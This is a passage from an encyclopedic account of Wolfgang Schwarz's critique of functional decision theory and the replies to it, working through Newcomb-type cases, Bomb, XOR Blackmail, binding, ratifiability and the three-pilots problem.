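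A defender could avoid the second problem by applying the theorem to the function's outputs instead of to acts, since "FDT returns 'refuse'" is certain on the supposition that FDT returns "refuse". But the coherence problem would remain, and the theorem would then cover preferences between outputs of a function rather than between things a person can do. Schwarz doesn't think a decision theory needs a representation theorem, but he objects to Yudkowsky and Soares claiming that Joyce's theorem carries over when it apparently doesn't.

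### Precedents and rivals

Schwarz also found the paper's scholarship poor because it did not mention Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory" or David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*. Both closely resemble FDT and start from cases like Blackmail and the twins. Gauthier argued that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it. The public version lists a 1994 article by Gauthier among similar ideas, but not his book or Fisher's work, so readers cannot learn from it what FDT adds to these proposals.

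Schwarz thinks most of Yudkowsky and Soares's criticisms of CDT and EDT are unoriginal, superficial or mistaken. For example, they say that a follower of EDT who is certain she will take $1 must take it even if she could have $100, because taking the $100 has probability zero and she cannot condition on it. This assumes that the expected utility of taking the $100 is undefined and that any defined expected utility beats an undefined one. Many philosophers deny the first assumption, and Schwarz sees no reason to accept the second.

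Schwarz points out that Ahmed and Huw Price have defended EDT against medical cases like the smoking lesion by arguing that such cases would have to be very unusual. Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree. They call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused", recommend abandoning it, and offer other cases against EDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main complaint about causal decision theory (CDT) is that it makes the agent imagine her act changing while her decision function stays the same, as if a working calculator displayed the wrong sum. Schwarz replies that a causal decision theorist who imagines taking one box also imagines her decision function returning "one box". The prediction stays the same, so it would have been wrong. Such an error is unlikely if the predictor is good, but it isn't mathematically impossible.

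### Bomb

MacAskill's 2019 critique adds a case in which following FDT is fatal. In Bomb, the last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100. Left is free, but she can see a bomb in it that will burn her to death if she takes that box. A long-dead predictor simulated her choice, and would have put a bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor, which made one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, left a note saying it had predicted that she would take Right.

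FDT recommends Left, because if the function returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have taken Left too, and the box would be empty. On the usual calculation, Left is better unless burning to death is as bad as losing 10²⁶ dollars, the $100 fee multiplied by a trillion trillion. CDT and EDT recommend Right.

A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* noticed that the advice depends on what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, the predictor learned only what the agent does when Left is empty, and an agent who sees a bomb can take Right without affecting the prediction. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* avoids this problem by stating that the prediction is about what the agent would do on seeing the bomb.

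Demski accepts the recommendation. He compares an agent who complains about the bomb to a gambler who takes an excellent bet, loses at odds of a trillion trillion to one, and then calls the bet irrational. He thinks a decision problem has to include some account of how people come to face it, and that one should judge a policy by its expected value before anyone knows which situation will arise.

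MacAskill objects that this standard would make people ignore what they learn. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but preferred hummus after tasting both, would have to choose avocado. Demski answers this well by pointing out that, before the tasting, the best policy is to choose whichever sandwich one turns out to like, which leads to hummus.

His standard determines exactly what to do in problems with one player and known probabilities, without requiring impossible suppositions. But it belongs to updateless decision theory, an older, related theory. Demski says that "FDT" was meant as an umbrella term and was partly deliberately vague, so he largely concedes the complaint that the paper leaves the theory undefined.

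### When two things compute the same function

MacAskill's deeper objection is that whether a predictor has run the agent's function is a matter of interpretation, and so FDT's advice is too. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means "negative" in both countries, but the same function if it means "positive" abroad. MacAskill thinks there are only two physical processes here, and whether they compute the same function depends on how we interpret them.

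Demski replies that people need facts about computation anyway, for instance to decide whether an organism is suffering. He admits that nobody has a satisfactory account of them. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* tries to do without one. An agent who follows its modified theory starts with CDT's recommendation. She then looks for processes that match her own decision-making once she relabels their inputs and outputs, as the two calculators match once their signs are relabelled. If she finds one, she works out what she would gain if it changed along with her choice, allowing for the chance that the match is not real. She departs from CDT only if she expects to gain by it.

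An agent can test for such matches in familiar ways, by comparing code, trying varied inputs, or checking a predictor's record with randomised trials. This is a reasonable answer to the calculator example, because the agent needs only a usable match, not the one true description of a machine. The answer does make FDT's advice depend on how good she is at finding matches, which the post accepts.

MacAskill also points out that many predictors don't run anything like the agent's function. A predictor might rely only on the fact that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. FDT would treat this as mere correlation and recommend two-boxing, although the appeal of one-boxing doesn't seem to depend on how the predictor works. If such a predictor were gradually turned into a simulator, FDT's advice would switch abruptly at some point. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts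 the switch and places it where the agent's choice starts to make a difference to what the predictor's method would return.

### "Cheating Death in Damascus"

The theory reached a leading philosophy journal in May 2020, when the *Journal of Philosophy* published Levinstein and Soares's (2020) defense of it, *Cheating Death in Damascus*. They answer some of Schwarz's complaints about scholarship. They discuss in detail how Joyce and Arntzenius handle cases in which CDT's advice keeps changing, and they offer new cases.

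In Death on Olympus, Death has predicted where the agent will be tomorrow and will wait for her there. She can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo, or pay to climb Mount Olympus, where dying would at least let her talk to the gods.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| She goes to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| She stays in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| She climbs Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

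Wherever Death is, she would do better in either city than on the mountain, so CDT rules out the climb. But Death is a perfect predictor and will be wherever she goes, so she will get nothing in either city and 500 on Olympus. FDT and EDT both recommend climbing. This is a cleaner challenge to CDT than the cases in the earlier paper, because it doesn't depend on how a causal decision theorist deals with unstable advice. Someone who accepts CDT's reasoning in Newcomb's Problem can still accept it here.

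Levinstein and Soares use a case called XOR Blackmail to separate FDT from EDT. A homeowner may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor who knows whether she has them sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if she either has no termites and would pay, or has termites and would refuse. A follower of EDT pays, because paying is evidence that she has no termites. Followers of CDT and FDT refuse, because paying doesn't get rid of termites.

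The calculation in the manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* repeats the slide that Schwarz criticised. It gives the expected cost of paying as 1,000,000*p* + 1,000 dollars, where *p* is the probability of termites. But if her function returns "pay" and she has termites, she never receives the letter and never pays, so the expected cost should be 1,000,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*). Refusing has an expected cost of 1,000,000*p*, so it is still better unless termites are certain.

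Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that FDT needs theories of counterpossible supposition and of similarity between algorithms, and that neither has been fully worked out. They maintain that it is clear what depends on what in the cases they discuss, but this isn't always so. They say that if Death consults a reliable appointment book, its contents depend on the agent's algorithm. Yet they deny that a predictor's prediction depends on a blue-eyed agent's algorithm if 99 per cent of blue-eyed people take both boxes and she looks only at eye colour. Both methods are reliable, so reliability can't explain the difference.

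The paper's publication supports Schwarz's view that the original was rejected for its presentation, not because its authors were outsiders. It also shows that a leading journal will publish a defence of FDT without a theory of counterpossibles. Few academics have adopted FDT since. In July 2026, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* quoted a critic's joke that one could count such academics on a hand missing four fingers. Its author, who has published academic work on decision theory, offered to add only "a small finger".

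### Later formal work

Researchers have since stated more precisely what an FDT agent varies. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) treats FDT as a version of CDT in which the agent chooses a decision rule instead of an act and uses logical instead of physical causation. This removes the ambiguity about whether the agent varies the act or the recommendation. The paper does not explain how to find the logical connections, and says that this would require something like a formal theory of logical causality.

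*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) includes in each decision problem a function that turns the agent's policy into the policies of the twins or predictors who depend on her. For a perfect twin, the function returns the agent's policy unchanged. For a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, it could turn a probability *s* of one-boxing into a probability 0.99*s* + 0.01(1 − *s*) of predicting one-boxing. One can then calculate the best policy with ordinary probabilities and without supposing anything impossible, so Schwarz's worries about contradiction and coherence do not arise. But somebody has to specify the function, and people who disagree about what depends on what will disagree about how to specify it.

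Other work tries to derive the connections. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical claims that no one has yet proved or refuted, so an agent can be uncertain about what her premises entail. Demski considers this a substantial answer to the worry about coherence. But when he replied to MacAskill, researchers had used the method only to define a kind of supposition closer to EDT's than to FDT's.

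*Operationalizing FDT* examines what it means to suppose a different output in Parfit's hitchhiker case. By the time the traveller asks whether her algorithm pays, she can see that she is in town, and whether she is there depends on the answer. In ordinary causal reasoning, an observation made before an act cannot depend on that act, because the act's effects come later. An FDT agent therefore has to set aside any observation that depends on her function's output.

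She may also have to set aside mathematical facts she already knows. The post suggests going back to what she believed before she knew them, or measuring how far an argument for one fact helps establish another. The first would reduce the threat of contradiction, since she would no longer be supposing something she knows to be false. The post doesn't fully work out either suggestion, and its best formulation of FDT still relies on intuition at one step.

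## Schwarz's own account of rational choice and his posts on language models

Schwarz sides with CDT in all three opening cases of his critique. But he agrees that refusing blackmail and staying silent alongside a twin have an apparent advantage, and that this raises an important issue. Similar situations are arguably common and have been throughout our evolutionary history, so one might expect evolution to have favoured people who choose as FDT recommends. He replies that evolution, or an engineer, could produce much the same behaviour by changing what the agent wants instead of its decision rule.

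### Changing what the agent wants

Suppose Twinky minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own. She then wants to keep the total as low as possible.

| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Twinky stays silent | 2 years in total | 10 years in total |
| Twinky confesses | 10 years in total | 10 years in total |

Silence is only weakly dominant here, though Schwarz calls it the dominant option. It is never worse than confessing, and it is better only if the clone stays silent too. If the clone stays silent with probability *p*, silence has an expected total of 10 − 8*p* years and confession a total of 10. Under CDT, Twinky should therefore stay silent unless she is certain that her clone will confess, in which case both options are equally good.

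If Twinky cares less about her clone than about herself, both may still confess. Let *w* be the weight she gives to each year her clone serves, compared with one of her own. If the clone stays silent, silence counts as 1 + *w* years and confession as 10*w*, so silence is better when *w* is above 1/9. If the clone confesses, silence counts as 10 years and confession as 5 + 5*w*, so silence is better only when *w* is above 1. If she cares half as much about her clone as about herself, it is best to match the clone's choice, so she should stay silent if she puts the chance of the clone's silence above 5/12. Two such prisoners who expected each other to confess would both do so and serve five years each.

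Pride has a similar effect in Blackmail. Once the threat has arrived, a proud Donald can either pay and feel humiliated, or be exposed and have the satisfaction of taking Stormy down with him. If he cares enough about these feelings, then under CDT he should refuse, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. In the version where he can avoid a ruinous $100,000 loss by paying one dollar, the feelings have to be worth more than $99,999 to him.

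A proud man and a follower of FDT act differently when the blackmailer threatens everybody. The follower of FDT pays any sum smaller than the cost of ruin, because a disposition to refuse would not have spared him the threat. The proud man refuses anyway. He has chosen well given his own desires, but an engineer who made him proud in order to protect his money would be disappointed. The engineer could instead make him want to defy only those blackmailers who pick their victims by predicting their responses, but that would amount to writing FDT's advice into his desires.

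James, the commenter who compared thought experiments to unit tests, objected to the whole approach. He agreed that adding things to the utility function can work around some of the problems of a bad decision theory, but he thought it meant giving up the distinction between goals and strategies. Without that distinction, he thought, there would be no standard for judging decision theories and no hope of a provably correct artificial general intelligence. Schwarz replied to James's other points but not to this one.

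He could have replied that he keeps the distinction. On his view, decision theory is about what an agent should do given her desires, and a selfish Twinky should still confess. Which desires evolution or an engineer should give her is a separate question. James's complaint is a stronger objection to the idea that new desires make FDT unnecessary, since an engineer may have to build a machine for a client whose goals are already fixed.

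Putting pride into the utility function fits how Schwarz treats other puzzles. In a post on redescribing outcomes, he notes that many alleged counterexamples to expected utility theory assume that people care only about material goods. For example, someone who politely takes the second-largest slice of cake seems to violate the theory if she cares only about the size of the slice, but not if she also cares about manners. The method needs restraint, because one could also make one-boxing rational under CDT by supposing that the agent enjoys leaving a thousand dollars behind. Pride and concern for others are safer additions because people plainly have them.

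For a world like ours, Schwarz would build an agent that follows CDT and cares what happens to others. This agent would still take both boxes in either version of Newcomb's Problem, but he doesn't mind, because he thinks such situations practically never arise.

### One-boxing without deciding to

Schwarz accepts that a rational person could take only one box. While teaching Newcomb's Problem, he noticed that few of his one-boxing students were reasoning as EDT recommends. After some discussion, many of the one-boxers wanted to take one box even when both were transparent. They argued that committing to one box makes the predictor likely to put the million in it.

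He thinks this argument is strongest when the agent knows about the problem before the predictor has acted. If she can commit herself at that point, she should. He means commitment in the strong sense that the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne call binding, in which she turns her future self into something like an automaton that will take one box whatever it then believes or wants. She later takes one box without *deciding* to, because she has left herself no decision to make. Schwarz can therefore hold both that nobody can rationally decide to one-box and that a rational agent might end up one-boxing.

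Binding is also useful outside Newcomb's Problem. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) retells an example from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, which is worth −10. No single piece affects whether she takes infinitely many, so she always does better by accepting the next one. She accepts them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself at the start to stop after, say, the twentieth piece, she would get nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden.

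Meacham distinguishes between binding as an extra act, available now, that has the same outcome as following a whole plan, and binding as the willpower to carry out whatever plan one has made. If Eve follows standard decision theory, only the extra act helps her. Willpower doesn't, because to carry out the plan she would at some point have to refuse a piece that the theory requires her to accept. Schwarz's automaton fits the idea of an extra act, since all the choosing happens when the agent binds herself.

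It is less clear whether being unable to bind oneself is a defect. Schwarz reads Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne as concluding that ideally rational agents need the ability to bind themselves, and he is somewhat sympathetic. But in the passage that Meacham quotes, they say that lacking this ability is not a deficiency, and that rational agents who lack it can be exploited in some situations. Meacham takes them to hold that a bad result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He rejects this principle, which would protect CDT from the objection that its followers end up poor in Newcomb's Problem. He compares it to excusing a theory's bad results because the agent could not choose at random. The comparison won't persuade Schwarz, who has argued in print that ideally rational agents do need to be able to randomise.

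In the standard version of Newcomb's Problem, the agent hears about the prediction only after the predictor has made it. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn has suggested that people should bind themselves to one-boxing in advance, in case they ever face the problem. Schwarz sees FDT as a generalisation of this idea, in which followers deliberately choose what successful agents are disposed to do rather than doing it blindly. He rejects the argument for binding oneself in advance because of cases like Newcomb's Revenge, where a disposition to one-box costs a million dollars.

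Schwarz uses a case he calls Middle Knowledge to argue that even a good plan may not be worth following. A left door leads to a box containing $7. A right door leads to a black box and a white box, of which the agent may take one. A psychologist has worked out which one she would take, and has put $10 in it and nothing in the other. The agent has no idea which it is. If she holds the contents fixed, as CDT requires, "go right and take black" and "go right and take white" are each worth $5, so the best plan is to go left for $7. Yet going right is worth $10, because once there she will take whichever box the psychologist expected. She should therefore go right, even if she is sure that she will follow the plan and go left. FDT avoids this conflict because, on FDT, the psychologist's prediction varies with the plan.

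### Choices that undermine themselves

In Middle Knowledge, the agent's expectations about her own choice affect how good her options look. Schwarz usually handles this by adding to CDT the condition that an act is permissible only if it is ratifiable, meaning that it has the highest expected utility given that the agent chooses it. One-boxing fails this test in Newcomb's Problem because, given that she takes one box, the million is probably there and she would get $1,000 more by taking both. Two-boxing passes because taking both boxes still looks better given that she takes both.

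Sometimes more than one act is ratifiable, and then the condition doesn't determine which to choose. If Twinky cares half as much about her clone as about herself, silence is ratifiable because, given her silence, the clone is probably silent too. Confession is also ratifiable, because if she confesses, the clone probably does too.

In other cases, no act passes. Suppose the traveller whom Death is waiting for can choose only between Aleppo and Damascus. If she settles on Aleppo, she should expect Death to be there and so prefer Damascus, and vice versa. Schwarz recommends indecision here. If she thinks she is equally likely to end up in either city, both look equally good, and she has no reason to prefer either to remaining undecided.

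But in *Decision problems without equilibria*, he admits that stable indecision isn't always available either. For example, Death might announce that he will also kill any traveller who hasn't settled on a city by noon. Both cities then look better than indecision, but whichever she settles on, the other looks better. Schwarz isn't sure what to say about problems without any stable answer. He also wonders whether the right response to them would be a reason to relax the condition in some cases where ratifiable acts exist.

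In *Why would you do that?*, Schwarz writes that he is generally happy with CDT and unimpressed by the alleged counterexamples. He has a more basic worry about how to state the theory, because an agent who asks how good the world would be if she chose A has to know what else would be true if she did.

Another of his posts, *Two Puzzles About Truthfulness*, shows how hard this can be. Someone has strong evidence that *L* is the true system of laws, that *L* is deterministic, and that the universe began in the exact state *P*. She has to affirm or deny "*L* and *P*", and wants to speak truly. Obviously she should affirm it. But *L* and *P* together determine what she does. If they entail that she affirms the claim, then it would have been false if she had denied it, so her denial would have been true. If they entail that she denies it, then her denial is false, but affirming the claim would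 have made it false too. On this reckoning, affirming has no advantage. She could avoid this result by holding *L* and *P* fixed while imagining the other choice, but then she would be imagining a contradiction.

Schwarz objects to FDT's use of counterpossible suppositions, and its defenders can fairly reply that CDT has a similar problem in a deterministic world. The problem seems less serious for CDT, because it arises when the agent is speaking about the laws and the distant past themselves, and few decisions depend on those, whereas FDT requires impossible suppositions in every choice.

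### The three pilots

The case that seems to trouble Schwarz most comes from a November 2022 comment on his FDT post. The commenter, D, who also came up with the dog-walker example, described an aircraft with three identical autopilots and a circuit that follows the majority. The design protects against cosmic rays, which can flip a bit in one autopilot and make it issue a wrong command.

D argued that an autopilot following CDT couldn't fly the plane. On a routine flight, the other two autopilots issue the same command and outvote the third whatever it does. So "turn left" and "turn right" have the same expected utility for the third, and it has no basis for choosing between them. Its command makes a difference only if the others have failed, and then the best thing is to land at the nearest airport.

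Schwarz first replied that the system seemed poorly designed. He said each autopilot should decide as if the others weren't there, and the plane should divert unless all three agree. D answered that an autopilot also needs to know how many others are working, because flying across the Atlantic on one is too risky. Designers could patch that too, but D thought these patches would all approximate some decision theory that nobody has yet described.

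In his first reply, Schwarz also replaced the autopilots with three human pilots who vote on whether to go on or divert. They needn't be clones, but they reach their conclusions from the same data, and they all know this. There is a tiny chance that cosmic rays have affected one of them, in which case it would be better to divert.

A numerical example shows how CDT goes wrong here. Suppose arriving with a healthy crew is worth 100, diverting 50, and arriving with an affected pilot 0. A pilot who knows she is healthy thinks that each of her colleagues has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being affected, that healthy pilots all vote alike, and that an affected pilot votes the opposite way. Given that she votes to go on, her colleagues are almost certainly healthy and voting the same way, so the expected value is about 99.8. Given that she votes to divert, it is about 50. Under EDT, she should therefore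 vote to go on.

Under CDT she holds her colleagues' votes fixed. If they agree with each other, her vote changes nothing. If they disagree, which has a probability of about 0.002, one of them is affected, and her vote decides between 0 and 50. Voting to divert is therefore better by about 0.1. Three healthy pilots who reason like this divert on every flight and get 50 each time instead of 100.

Schwarz agreed that, intuitively, the pilots should vote to go on, and called CDT's apparent verdict "perplexing". He later wrote a separate post on the problem, *The three pilots problem for CDT*, where the pilots are on a spaceship bound for Betelgeuse that could stop at a service station on a nearby moon.

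The pilots' vote is awkward for the rest of Schwarz's position. He set Newcomb's Problem aside because nothing like it happens in worlds like ours, but he describes the vote as a Newcomb-type problem that is relatively easy to set up. He also can't solve it by changing what the pilots want, as he did with Twinky, because they already want the same thing. Binding themselves would help, but only if they could do it before the vote.

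What CDT recommends also depends on the question he raised in *Why would you do that?*. In one of his versions with autopilots, a split vote would mean that at least one of them was broken. If one autopilot voted to divert while the others voted to go on, the flight would still go on, but with a broken autopilot, so Schwarz thinks CDT would recommend voting to go on. In another version, voting differently wouldn't change the autopilots' condition, and CDT recommends voting to divert. The human pilots seem closer to this second version, since an unusual vote doesn't make a pilot ill.

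FDT gives the pilots the intuitive advice if their votes come from the same decision function. It is unclear whether they do when the pilots are different people who have merely seen the same data. D thought FDT would do even worse than CDT with the autopilots and crash the plane. An autopilot makes many decisions a second, and if it imagined having issued a different command all along, it would be steering an imaginary plane with a different past.

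Schwarz doubted this at first but came to see the worry, and wanted a simple example to confirm it. Whether D's worry applies depends on which of the function's outputs vary together. If an autopilot varies only its response to the current instrument readings, its earlier commands stay the same and it can steer by the real readings. If it also varies its responses to similar readings from a moment ago, the worry applies.

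### AI systems and language models

In the exchange about autopilots, Schwarz said he wasn't sure whether arbitrary AI systems should follow CDT, even setting aside that CDT is computationally intractable. He suggested that if a system interacts with others in a known way, it might be better to treat it as part of a larger agent and optimise that agent as a whole. He added that voting paradoxes, in which sensible individual preferences combine into incoherent group preferences, are a reason against building the larger agent out of autonomous parts with their own preferences.

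This suits the autopilots, which engineers design together for a single purpose. It doesn't help a pilot who is already in a badly designed system and has to vote, and Schwarz conceded that what she should do remains an open question. It also doesn't commit him to FDT's advice for Twinky and her clone, who have separate interests and no common designer.

D also suspected that CDT assumes a particular physics, in which causes work like dominoes knocking each other over. Schwarz agreed that the theory's causal assumptions probably need questioning. He pointed out that Brian Skyrms and David Lewis had developed versions of CDT that don't treat causation as a basic force in nature.

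None of the 24 consecutive posts that Schwarz published from late November 2024 into 2026 is about language models. The closest are two about minds and computers. In *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, Schwarz discusses J. R. Lucas's argument that the human mind can do things that no Turing machine, an idealised computer, can. Lucas argues that if a machine generated all the mathematics a person accepts, the person could see the truth of a statement that, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the machine could not prove.

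In *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, Schwarz assumes, without being certain, that a program could generate experiences by simulating an ordinary person. He is still moderately confident that he isn't in a simulation, because he thinks such scenarios have a lower prior probability and make his evidence less likely.
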